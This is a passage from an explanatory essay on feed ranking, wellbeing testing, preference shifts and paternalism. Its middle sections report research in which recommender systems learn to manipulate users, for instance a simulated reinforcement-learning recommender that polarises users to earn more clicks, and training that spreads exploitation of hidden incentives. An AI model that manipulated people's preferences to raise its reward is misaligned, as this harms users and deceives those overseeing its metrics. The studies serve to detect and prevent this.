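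After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. This is some evidence that a calmer feed doesn't have to be duller, but enjoying an app more doesn't necessarily make someone's life better. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so a platform that measured only those actions would have found little difference between the feeds.

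### How many people a wellbeing test needs

A person's wellbeing has so many causes that the effect of a feed is hard to detect in a small sample. For a test that compares two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its power) of detecting the effect if it exists. The numerator is about 15.7.

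| True effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.15 SD (hiding toxic posts) | 700 |
| 0.06 SD (leaving Facebook) | 4,400 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people. A change in ranking should usually affect wellbeing less than leaving the platform does, so a realistic test needs a sample size towards the bottom of the table. Measuring each person's wellbeing before the test as well as afterwards reduces the number of people needed. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first one cuts that number by about half.

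Most independent researchers cannot afford samples this large. Stray and colleagues spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, and 3,739 people completed the final survey, which comes to more than $100 each. At that rate, two groups of 157,000 would cost over $30 million. The team had planned to pay $20 for each person who installed the extension, but advertisements were costing $50 to $90, according to its *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*.

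A large platform can recruit people much more cheaply. If 2% of users answer a survey, the platform would have to ask about 8 million people per group to get 157,000 replies, which is feasible for a service with a billion users. It would still have to correct for differences between users who reply and those who don't, and it should run the test for months, because users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

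Even the largest platform couldn't measure the effect of a single post this way. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a day for five weeks, or 3,500 posts, and together they lower her wellbeing by 0.06 SD. If every post contributed equally, each would lower it by about 0.000017 SD. A platform would need roughly 53 billion people in each group to detect an effect that small.

Some posts affect people far more than the average post does, and asking about mood right after a post might detect a larger effect. But the answer would measure a passing feeling, which may be gone by the end of the session. So no platform could fill in the mood column of the three-post example for longer-lasting wellbeing.

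A platform can instead use wellbeing to choose between ranking policies. It might give friends' posts more weight in one group's feed and survey answers more weight in another's, then compare the groups' wellbeing after six months. The platform would still score individual posts on things it can predict, such as clicks or endorsements, and use the wellbeing results to help set the weights. The sample size needed limits how many policies a platform can try. Detecting a difference of 0.01 standard deviations between each of ten policies and the current feed would take about 1.7 million survey replies, and more to allow for the likelihood that the best of the ten came first partly by luck.

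### How Facebook counted meaningful interactions

Because wellbeing tests are slow and expensive, platforms usually rely on a proxy, something they can measure within days and expect to change along with wellbeing. Facebook did this in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. He cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about is good for wellbeing, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

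To rank posts by meaningful interaction, Facebook had to define it in terms of behaviour it could record. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, from internal documents, that a like counted for one point, a plain reshare for five and a substantial comment for 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Under those weights, a post expected to get 50 likes scores 50 points. One expected to get ten likes and two substantial comments scores 70, so it ranks higher whether the comments are condolences or insults.

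The newspaper also reported that Facebook's researchers had warned of unhealthy effects on political posts and news, because publishers and parties were learning that outrage brought comments and reshares. Facebook doesn't appear to have published any experiment on how the change affected users' wellbeing, so the change may have helped people whose feeds were mostly family news. But once the weights were in place, the ranker maximised a kind of engagement. Even if the original research was right about close friendships, that wouldn't show that a feed with more comments makes people happier.

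Proxies of this kind often come from comparisons between people. If users who comment more are happier, the reason may be that cheerful people are more sociable, not that commenting makes people happier. Allcott and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of Facebook and Instagram without using their random assignment, by comparing people who used the platforms to different degrees and by following the same people over time. The results were biased in unpredictable directions, and some had the wrong sign. A platform that chose a proxy in the same way could maximise something harmful.

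Even a proxy that affects wellbeing can fail if the ranking also affects wellbeing in some other way. Filtering out abuse might well calm people down, but if the filter also cuts them off from what their friends are talking about, the loneliness could outweigh the benefit even as the platform's toxicity measure improves.

A platform can check a proxy by looking across many experiments to see whether the feed changes that improve the proxy most also improve wellbeing most. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge shows how much data this takes. Of its five rankings, the one with the second-worst effect on people's experiences had the best estimate for wellbeing, but the wellbeing estimates were all so close to zero that their order is probably due to chance. A platform would need dozens of much larger tests before it could trust a proxy, and it would have to keep running some afterwards because creators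 learn to produce whatever ranks well under the proxy.

### People harmed behind a good average

Suppose a new ranking improves wellbeing by 0.02 SD for 90% of users and lowers it by 0.18 SD for the other 10% (these numbers are also invented). The average effect is zero, so a platform with a hundred million users would make ten million of them worse off with no change in its main result.

The platform could detect this harm fairly easily if it knew in advance who was at risk. Detecting an effect of 0.18 SD takes about 480 people from the vulnerable tenth in each group, or 4,800 users per group in all. It's much harder when nobody knows who is vulnerable. A platform that checks 20 kinds of user for harm should expect about one false alarm, but if it checks only a few, it may miss the people who are suffering. Detecting a difference between the effects on two halves of the sample also takes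 four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

Leaving Instagram may have helped young women more than other users. In the Instagram experiment, women aged 18 to 24 who left improved by 0.111 SD, compared with 0.041 for the whole sample, and the effect in every other group was less than half as large. But Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the evidence that the groups really differed was borderline. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, helped people over 35 more than younger users. Neither study included anyone under 18.

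A platform can guard against some of this by naming the groups it is most worried about before a test begins and recruiting enough of them to get a clear answer. It can also report how many people cross the cut-off on a symptom scale, as Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did, since an average can stay the same while more people become ill. If the platform finds that a ranking cheers up most users slightly but makes a few seriously anxious, it still has to decide how to weigh the small improvements against the serious harm.

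## Checking whether the feed changes the preferences it serves

A platform that ranks by what users want can raise its score by finding posts that suit them better or by changing them so that they like the posts it has. A preference shift is a change in what someone wants caused by what her feed shows her. Ranking by reflective preference doesn't rule out preference shifts, because months of scrolling can affect a person's considered opinions as well as her clicks.

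Suppose a user values hobby posts at 6 and outrage posts at 5. These numbers are invented, but real ones could come from careful survey answers. A month of outrage posts changes the values to 3 for hobby posts and 8 for outrage posts, while a month of hobby posts doesn't change them.

| | Value of hobby posts | Value of outrage posts |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, or after a month of hobby posts | 6 | 5 |
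| After a month of outrage posts | 3 | 8 |

The hobby feed is better by her initial preferences. But if a platform gave each feed to a random half of its users and asked them a month later how much they valued what they saw, the hobby group would answer 6 and the outrage group 8. The platform would therefore launch the outrage feed, with its users' sincere approval.

The result also depends on how long the test runs. If the platform adds up satisfaction each month, and the user's preferences change at the end of the first month, the hobby feed is ahead after one month (6 to 5) and the outrage feed is ahead after two (13 to 12). Longer tests can detect the slow benefits of better content, as YouTube found with tabloid-style videos, but they also give the user more time to approve of a feed after it has changed her preferences.

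### How a ranker learns to change its users

A ranker can learn to change people without anyone intending it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting, but also because it changes users' interests to make them more predictable or drives away users who are hard to predict.

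Many rankers can't exploit this because they learn only from the immediate response to each recommendation. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden in such cases and show that a seemingly harmless change in training can reveal it. In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that optimizes only for the current round should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did.

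The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each learner still considered only the current round, but learners that had been cooperating tended to score higher. Copying them spread their behaviour, and large populations often ended up cooperating.

They also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in who stayed. The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

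A product team does something similar when it A/B tests versions of the ranker and keeps the one with the best retention. Even if each version only predicts the next click, the selection favours any version that happens to make users easier to please. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case, and a team that compares a few versions selects much less strongly than a program that repeats the process hundreds of times.

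Other recommenders are designed to plan ahead, using reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it "user tampering" when such a recommender manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement later. By their definition, a recommender exploits tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect what users want.

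They trained a recommender on five kinds of simulated user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. It made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. But the simulation assumes that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users click more on posts from their own side, up to a rate of 75%. As a made-up example, if ten right-wing posts were enough to raise this user's rate to 75%, those ten would get one click on average and the next 20 left-wing posts would get 15, for a total of 16.

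The recommender learned this kind of strategy. It spent most of the first quarter inferring the user's politics, showed mainly opposing posts in the second quarter, and then switched to posts from the user's own side. It did this with both left-wing and right-wing users. Centrists mostly got what they already liked, because the recommender had no way to polarise them.

A much simpler recommender picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the one that had done best. It got a similar number of clicks, so a platform couldn't have told it from the manipulative one by counting clicks. In this simulation, a platform would have lost few clicks by avoiding manipulation, but repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy.

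Kasirzadeh and Evans attribute the risk to algorithms that plan ahead to maximize engagement. Replacing clicks with survey answers wouldn't remove it. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise whenever an algorithm learns from human feedback, because it can get better feedback by making people easier to satisfy.

### Forecasting shifts before launch

A platform could try to predict how a new ranker would change users' preferences before anyone uses it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers a user's current preferences from her history and predicts her next choice. To forecast her preferences after many rounds with the new ranker, the researchers have the ranker pick a list of posts, use the model to simulate her choice,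 add that choice to her history and repeat.

Carroll and colleagues compare the forecast with two "safe" shifts, meaning changes they trust not to be especially harmful. Either the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, or they change as they would if she saw random posts. The researchers call the changes under random posts "natural" and use them to approximate life without a recommender.

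They then score the posts she chooses against three sets of preferences: those she developed under the new ranker, those she started with, and those she would have developed with random posts. An ordinary ranker maximises only the first score, while the penalised ranker maximises the sum of all three. Making her happier with her feed still raises that sum, but low scores on the other two can offset the increase.

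| Average total value, judged by | Short-sighted ranker | Far-sighted ranker | Far-sighted, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences developed under the ranker | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences developed with random posts | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A platform normally sees only the top row, where the far-sighted ranker does best. Judged by users' initial preferences, the same ranker scored slightly below zero. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%, but that was still within 8% of the short-sighted ranker's.

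All the users in this study were simulated, and the researchers made users with certain preferences more predictable so that a ranker would benefit from pushing others towards those preferences. The results show that the penalty can work when a ranker has this opportunity, but the study didn't measure how often the opportunity arises in real feeds.

The forecasts were accurate enough to put the rankers in the right order, but not to show that any one of them was harmless. When the researchers trained a far-sighted ranker on their learned model of users, the model estimated the ranker's total across the three rows at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36.

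The method must also assume a rule that connects preferences to choices, and it treats whatever drives a choice at the time as the preference. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't capture long-term preferences. The method would count a self-control problem as a preference, just as a click-based ranker does. The random feed is also a questionable baseline, since random posts may change people too. And the method would penalize a ranker for teaching users something useful if random posts wouldn't have taught it.

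### Which version of the user should judge

The user in the hobby example initially thinks one feed is better and later thinks another is, so a platform has to decide which judgment to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight possible answers in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The table applies them to the hobby example over 12 months, assuming the user would otherwise have the hobby feed.

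| Whose preferences judge the feed | Feed chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hers in each month as it happens | Outrage (93 to 72) | Favours making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end of the year | Outrage (96 to 72) | Ignores any objection she had earlier |
| Hers at the start | Hobby (72 to 60) | Holds her to wishes she may outgrow |
| Those she would have developed without the ranker | Hobby | Gives up on helping her to improve on them |
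| Hers in each month, but the ranker may not alter how they develop | Hobby | May rule out almost anything useful |
| Her current ones, looking only one month ahead | Hobby | Overlooks costs that come later |
| Those that somebody has decided are correct | Either | Somebody has to decide |
| Those of every version she could become, each with a veto over changes from the status quo | Hobby | Often leaves only the status quo |

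According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning in effect use the rule in the top row. They illustrate the danger with Bob, who strongly dislikes conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he became a believer. A recommender that plans at least a few steps ahead and counts his satisfaction at each moment will convert him despite his early dislike.

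Most of the rules choose the hobby feed, but only because the user started out preferring it. If she had joined after a month of outrage on another platform, her initial preferences would be 3 and 8, and a ranker that followed them would show her outrage indefinitely, even if she later had second thoughts. The veto rule similarly favors the feed already in place. If that were the outrage feed, the version of her that prefers it would veto a switch to the hobby feed.

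Following initial preferences can also change a person for the worse. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He will hate being a poet if he becomes one. An assistant that follows his initial wish will push him into poetry and keep him there.

Looking only a short way ahead protects the user in the hobby example, but a ranker that doesn't account for later effects will always choose clickbait. So platforms can't solve the problem just by choosing the right planning period.

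Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple and use no data from people. But the examples assume that the platform knows exactly what each version of the user wants and how the feed changes her, so better data alone wouldn't solve these problems.

### Evidence from people

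In all of these simulations, researchers wrote the rules for how users change. The results show what a ranker might do if people change in those ways, but not whether people actually do. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind real recommenders have.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a real feed has lasting effects on what people choose. The researchers randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants answered surveys before and after, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm both on and off.

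People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative in their views on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also followed more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed kept about the same views and went on following the same kinds of account.

The follow lists help explain why. The algorithm showed people activists they hadn't been following, and some people followed them. The activists' posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. That figure is less certain than the others because fewer than 600 participants in the whole experiment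 shared their feeds at the end.

A chronological feed is an imperfect record of what someone would want without an algorithm, because the algorithm may have influenced whom they follow. Researchers often use this feed as a neutral baseline, including in studies of whether X favours posts that clash with users' values, so the baseline may already include some of the algorithm's effects.

The experiment found no detectable effect on party identification, hostility between parties or wellbeing. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that made them easier to influence. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality. Following an account is also only indirect evidence that a user's preferences changed, since she might have liked those activists earlier if she had known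 about them.

Feeds can change beliefs even when users think highly of the posts. *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes an experiment in which Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen built a miniature social network. Nearly 500 people first reacted to short arguments on political and social topics. About 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after seeing feeds that different algorithms had compiled from those arguments.

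Participants tended to find the most engaging posts interesting, insightful and high-quality, but those posts were more likely to leave them with polarised and inaccurate beliefs. A platform that surveyed these people about the posts would have received good ratings and learned nothing about the errors. Two alternatives helped on some topics but not on others. One favoured posts that different groups approved of, and the other favoured posts likely to make beliefs more accurate.

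Preferences are distinct from beliefs but often depend on them. Someone who comes to believe that her opponents are dangerous may sincerely want more posts about that danger. But the experiment measured beliefs right after people saw the feed, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

Neither experiment shows that a real ranker learned to change people because doing so improves its results. X's effect on follow lists could be a side effect of showing people whatever gets a response. A ranker that gave up clicks early on to get more later, as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did, would be better evidence of tampering.

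### Learning and acquired tastes

One objection is that a good feed should change some of what people want. Someone who watches cooking videos learns to cook and then wants harder recipes. Many people dislike opera at first and come to love it.

Algorithms can broaden people's interests as well as narrow them. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) reports a large randomised experiment that compared posts chosen by an algorithm with posts shared by other users. The algorithm showed people fewer unfamiliar posts, but people engaged with those posts so much more readily that the posts they engaged with were more novel overall. The experiment measured engagement, not whether people acquired lasting tastes.

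The researchers who study preference shifts accept the objection. Krueger and colleagues say they don't want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. They distinguish between a ranker with no incentive to change people's preferences and one with an incentive to keep those preferences the same. The first lets people develop, while the second would work against a user who was losing interest in a subject.

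The initial and later versions of a person often agree. The would-be cook wanted to learn at the start and is glad afterwards that she did. It is harder to judge cases where the initial version objects. Suppose we replace "outrage" with "opera" in the hobby example and keep the numbers the same. The user prefers hobby posts at first, but after a month of opera she values it at 8 and her hobby at 3. Many people would welcome this change but regret the change to outrage. Carroll and colleagues similarly note that the influence on Bob can seem desirable if the story is different, even when the mathematics is identical. No formula based only on how much each version values each feed can tell these cases apart.

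A platform therefore needs to know how the change happened. If the user asked to be introduced to opera, her request is a reason to keep showing it to her through a dull first month. If she now wants outrage posts because of something false she learned from them, her new preference deserves less weight. Burton's experiment suggests that researchers can measure this when a question has a right answer, but there is no similar test for musical taste.

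People also adjust their wants to what they can get. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences and usually illustrate them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The user's declining interest in her hobby may be an example, since she may have stopped missing hobby posts after a month without them. If so, her satisfaction with the feed is weak evidence about whether she has lost something, because the adjustment would hide the loss.

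Adaptive preferences aren't always bad, since it can be sensible to stop wanting what one can't have. But a platform controls what its users see. If a user says she no longer wants posts about a hobby after the feed has stopped showing them, the platform can restore those posts for a few weeks and then ask again. If her interest returns, her earlier answer reflected what the feed offered more than a settled change of taste.

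### Holdouts and repeated surveys

The most useful check is a holdout, a random group of users who keep a different feed for months or years while everyone else gets the new ranking. In an invented example, 20% of users in both groups say at the start that they want more outrage posts. Six months later, 35% of users with the new ranking say so, compared with 24% in the holdout. An election or a scandal may explain the four points that both groups gained. The other 11 points are the effect of the new ranking relative to the holdout's feed.

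*Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) uses a similar comparison to study beliefs. Users also learn from offline conversations, but the paper argues that this doesn't invalidate the comparison, which only concerns how their beliefs would differ if they saw one feed rather than the other. A platform can make the comparison without knowing what anyone would want in a world without feeds.

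Such effects are also easier to detect than effects on wellbeing, because the survey questions are directly about posts. Reliably detecting an 11-point difference takes fewer than 300 answers per group, though a one-point difference takes about 29,000.

The platform should survey the same people with the same questions each time, starting before they see the new ranking. Otherwise it can mistake a change in who uses the app for a change in what people want. If 50 of 100 users prefer hobby posts and 50 prefer outrage, and half of the hobby fans leave, the share who prefer outrage rises from 50% to 67% although nobody changed their mind. Counting the people who leave, and surveying them if possible, helps the platform tell these two changes apart.

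Both groups should also rate posts from both feeds. In the hobby example, each group would prefer its own feed. Because the platform assigned people at random, this disagreement is evidence that the feeds changed their preferences. A platform that asks each group only about its own posts would miss the disagreement. If both groups prefer the same feed, the platform doesn't have to decide whose preferences count.

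The results from X suggest that the choice of people for the holdout matters. People who have used an algorithmic feed for years may show no change when it is turned off, because they keep the accounts it led them to follow. A holdout of new users avoids this, although new users may not be typical. The platform can also save each person's follow list at the start and check later which accounts they added and whether the feed had suggested them. When the test ends, the platform can give both groups the same feed and check whether the differences between them fade.

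Outside researchers can do some of this. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation, but they had to rely mostly on participants' word that they had used the assigned feed, and they couldn't keep people on it for years. A platform can much more easily check which feed people use and keep them on it for that long.

If a check finds that a user's preferences have shifted, the platform shouldn't automatically reverse the shift, since she may have learned something. It could show her what she said she wanted when she joined next to what she says she wants now, and ask which her feed should follow.

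## Judging the charge of paternalism

If a platform moves outrage clips down the feed because its users regret watching them, some users will object that what they watch is none of the platform's business. They are accusing it of paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choices for that person's own good. Whether the accusation is fair depends on whether the platform followed a user's request, guessed at a wish she never stated, or set her wishes aside to improve her score on a mood survey.

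### What counts as paternalism

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force an adult to do something only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill. The first is utilitarian and concerns the results of interfering. According to The New York Review of Books, Mill thought outsiders lack the information to know what is good for someone. The second is that free choice has value in itself. For Mill, a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could design a better one. Dworkin points out that the utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against interfering, since interference may sometimes do more good than harm.

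In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin defines someone as acting paternalistically towards a person if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

The condition about liberty is the hardest to apply to feeds. When a platform moves a post down, a user who wants it can usually still search for it. Dworkin describes a father who distrusts one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. This doesn't seem to interfere with the child's liberty, since the child had no legal claim to the money. Similarly, a user has little claim to see a stranger's clip that the platform found, but she has a better claim to see posts from a friend she chose to follow. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition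 that also counts interference with a person's decision-making, which could cover many changes to a ranking.

The condition about motive excludes a lot of what platforms do. A platform that demotes hostile posts to protect the people attacked in them, or to please advertisers, isn't acting paternalistically, though people may object for other reasons.

Philosophers also distinguish paternalists by how far they would go. Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, while a hard paternalist might stop him even if he knows. A message telling a user that she has been scrolling for two hours is soft paternalism at most, because she can close it and carry on. Weak paternalists interfere only when people choose means that defeat their own ends, as when someone who values safety above convenience doesn't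 wear a seatbelt. Strong paternalists also interfere when they think people's ends are mistaken.

### Serving, guessing and overriding

If a user asks for less outrage and the platform shows her less, she has consented, so by Dworkin's definition this isn't paternalism. Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, says that "paternalism" would lose any useful meaning if it covered all the expertise people hire voluntarily, including that of mechanics and chefs. He was replying to Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, who calls even a satnav paternalistic because it is supposed to find a better route to the driver's destination than she would. But Sunstein considers this paternalism about means, not ends, and has no objection to it, so on cases like this the two disagree mainly about what to call paternalism.

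A user's own request can still restrict her later. If she asks on Sunday for a week without outrage clips but wants them back on Tuesday night, a platform that refuses is holding her to her earlier wish. Some participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment knowingly set daily caps that they couldn't extend. A user who makes an ordinary request hasn't agreed to a lock that the platform adds to it.

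Now suppose the user hasn't told the platform what she wants. The platform infers from her return visits, or from how similar people answered a survey, that on reflection she would want less outrage. If the inference is right, the platform is serving her own ends. But she hasn't consented, and the platform will be wrong about some people. In the three-post example, 200 of every thousand viewers would endorse seeing the outrage clip, and a ranking based on average endorsement moves it down for them too.

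Inferring what users want isn't paternalistic in itself. A platform that ranks by clicks does it too, usually without asking them. The charge is stronger when the platform acts on a guess about a user's wishes that contradicts what she does.

Ranking by measured wellbeing can go further, overruling both a user's behaviour and her considered judgement. It is strong paternalism to hide war news from a user who has decided to keep following it, in order to raise a mood score that she may care about less than being informed. If she chose to follow the news accounts and the platform hides their posts without telling her, this probably meets all three of Dworkin's conditions.

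The platform can't defend itself against the charge of paternalism by claiming that its survey simply measures what is good for the user. The economist Douglas Bernheim writes that treating welfare as directly measurable runs into "serious conceptual difficulties". One practical difficulty is that people's reports of how satisfied they are with life depend partly on what they are thinking about when they answer.

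### Whether there is a true preference to find

People who favour ranking by reflection often picture the user as a sensible person whose impulses get in her way. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, deny that there is any such person underneath. They criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what someone would have chosen with full information, attention and self-control. They argue that this method assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that economists have studied the shell in detail without offering a psychological account of the agent.

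In one experiment they describe, students given a free coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups had the same options, so the difference seems irrational, but the data don't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers choosing free snacks for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. The time of day isn't a good reason to choose differently, but that doesn't settle whether an apple or a Mars bar is the right choice.

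Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man called Joe but has perfect information, attention and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. But if reasoning doesn't settle how to weigh pleasure against health, he makes no error by taking the more prominent one, as Joe does. A perfectly rational user might likewise read whichever comes first in her feed, her friend's news or the explainer. She would then have no true preference between them for a platform to discover.

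The authors accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy supply. Clicking on a headline that promises something the article doesn't contain is probably also such a mistake. So a platform can accept their argument and still demote deceptive clickbait, but it can't assume that watching a clip was a mistake whenever people regret it.

The argument is strongest against platforms that infer unstated preferences, and against models like Kleinberg and colleagues', which treats the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. A platform that follows a user's request doesn't need a theory of the true self. The argument doesn't support ranking by clicks either, since clicks depend on context at least as much as survey answers do.

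Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which roughly concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. But if two of a user's attitudes conflict, a platform still has to decide which one to follow. Whitman and Rizzo (2015), in *The Problematic Welfare Standards of Behavioral Paternalism*, argue that inconsistency doesn't justify paternalists in making that choice for her.

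### What a platform would need to know

Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, develop Mill's point that outsiders know too little. They assume for the sake of argument that people have true preferences and that biases are real. To improve on people's choices, policymakers would still have to know those preferences, how large each bias is, what people already do to correct it, how outside help would change those efforts, how the biases interact, and how all this varies from person to person.

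Feed designers would need to know how users already limit their own scrolling and whether they misjudge its harm. A user who charges her phone in the kitchen at night has already dealt with part of her problem, and she may start taking it to bed if the platform promises a calmer feed. Another user may give in to temptation easily but also exaggerate how much scrolling harms her. If the platform removes only the temptation, she may use the app less than would be good for her.

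Rizzo and Whitman also question why economists usually side with the patient self. In Laibson's example, a person plans to wait for the longer massage, then takes the shorter one when the time comes. She would be just as consistent if she always took the shorter one as if she always waited.

They cite a study by the economist Joel Waldfogel in which people got 10% to 18% more value per dollar from things they bought themselves than from gifts. Most givers were friends and relatives, who presumably knew the recipients better than a policymaker would. A platform doesn't know a user personally, but it has a record of thousands of her choices, so the study is only weak evidence about how well a platform would choose for her.

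Rizzo and Whitman don't assume that every choice reflects what a person really wants. A worker who often drinks away his wages may take a route home that avoids the bar, or ask his employer to pay them into his bank account. These choices show that he has a self-control problem. To find out whether a better remedy exists, Rizzo and Whitman would offer him one and see whether he takes it. They give less weight to what people say, because someone may want to appear prudent without being willing to make the sacrifices prudence requires.

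The *Digital Addiction* experiment nearly meets this standard, since most participants would give up money to keep their limits. Rizzo and Whitman should therefore accept it as evidence that many participants wanted help limiting the time they spent, but not that they wanted a different ranking.

Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how many people recognise such problems in themselves. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some issue of self-control. Sugden objects that the question was very easy to say yes to, and that it began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue. He would rather count how many people use tools such as a button that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, people used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or one for every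 900 users. At that rate, though, almost 6% of users would lock themselves out in a year if each was a different person.

Sunstein has since argued that behavioural economists can, or plausibly could, overcome the knowledge problem. Rizzo and Whitman dispute this in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*. Platforms are better placed than legislators to deal with differences between people, since they can experiment and give each user a different feed. But more data about a user's conflicting preferences won't show which is the true one.

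### Respectable tastes and the insult of correction

People can also regret too much self-control. Rizzo and Whitman complain that economists worry about people who care too much about the present and ignore those who care too much about the future. They cite research by Ran Kivetz and Anat Keinan, who concluded that consumers are sometimes too farsighted and regret it in the long run. Someone who spends every evening on explainers may later wish she had laughed more.

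Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The parent may be right, but the child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate really is pleasurable. Outrage and gossip can be real pleasures too. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people enjoyed the article that matched their actual preferences more than the one that matched their ideal preferences.

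This objection would apply even if everyone answered surveys honestly. A user may sincerely believe that she should want lectures because people she admires watch them. If the platform acts on that belief, it promotes respectable tastes at the expense of things she enjoys and has no good reason to give up. But the objection is stronger against asking users to describe an ideal feed than against asking them to reflect in general. Someone can think carefully and decide that half an hour of silly videos was what she needed, and platforms should ask questions that allow that answer.

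Others object that correcting people is disrespectful even when it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Kantian views, denying an adult the right to make her own decisions, however mistaken, treats her as a means to her own good. Hausman and Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, distinguish rational persuasion from exploiting flaws in people's decision-making to steer their choices. A platform gives a user a reason to skip a clip if it tells her that most viewers regretted it, but not if it moves the clip down the feed because she rarely scrolls that far. A platform can't explain the position of every post, but moving a post is much less disrespectful if the user chose the rule that moved it.

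### How far the replies go

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein accept that nudging people for their own good is paternalistic, but they limit what paternalists may do by requiring that they aim to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". They define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters what people do, without forbidding anything or significantly changing incentives.

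The standard works well for someone who wants to take his medicine but forgets, or who smokes and wants to quit. It is harder to apply when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Mary, who would be equally content with a cheap or an expensive health plan if she were automatically enrolled in it. The hobby and outrage feeds present the same problem if users come to prefer whichever one they get. Sunstein accepts that the standard only narrows the options in such cases. He would choose among the remaining options by investigating people's welfare directly or by looking at what informed people pick when they choose for themselves.

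Sugden replies that people's judgements may remain unstable even after the nudge. A patient may agree to an operation because his doctor stressed its benefits, then read about the risks on a website and wish he had refused. Similarly, a user may be happy with her feed at night and regret it the next morning. Asking her to judge for herself doesn't settle which judgement should count.

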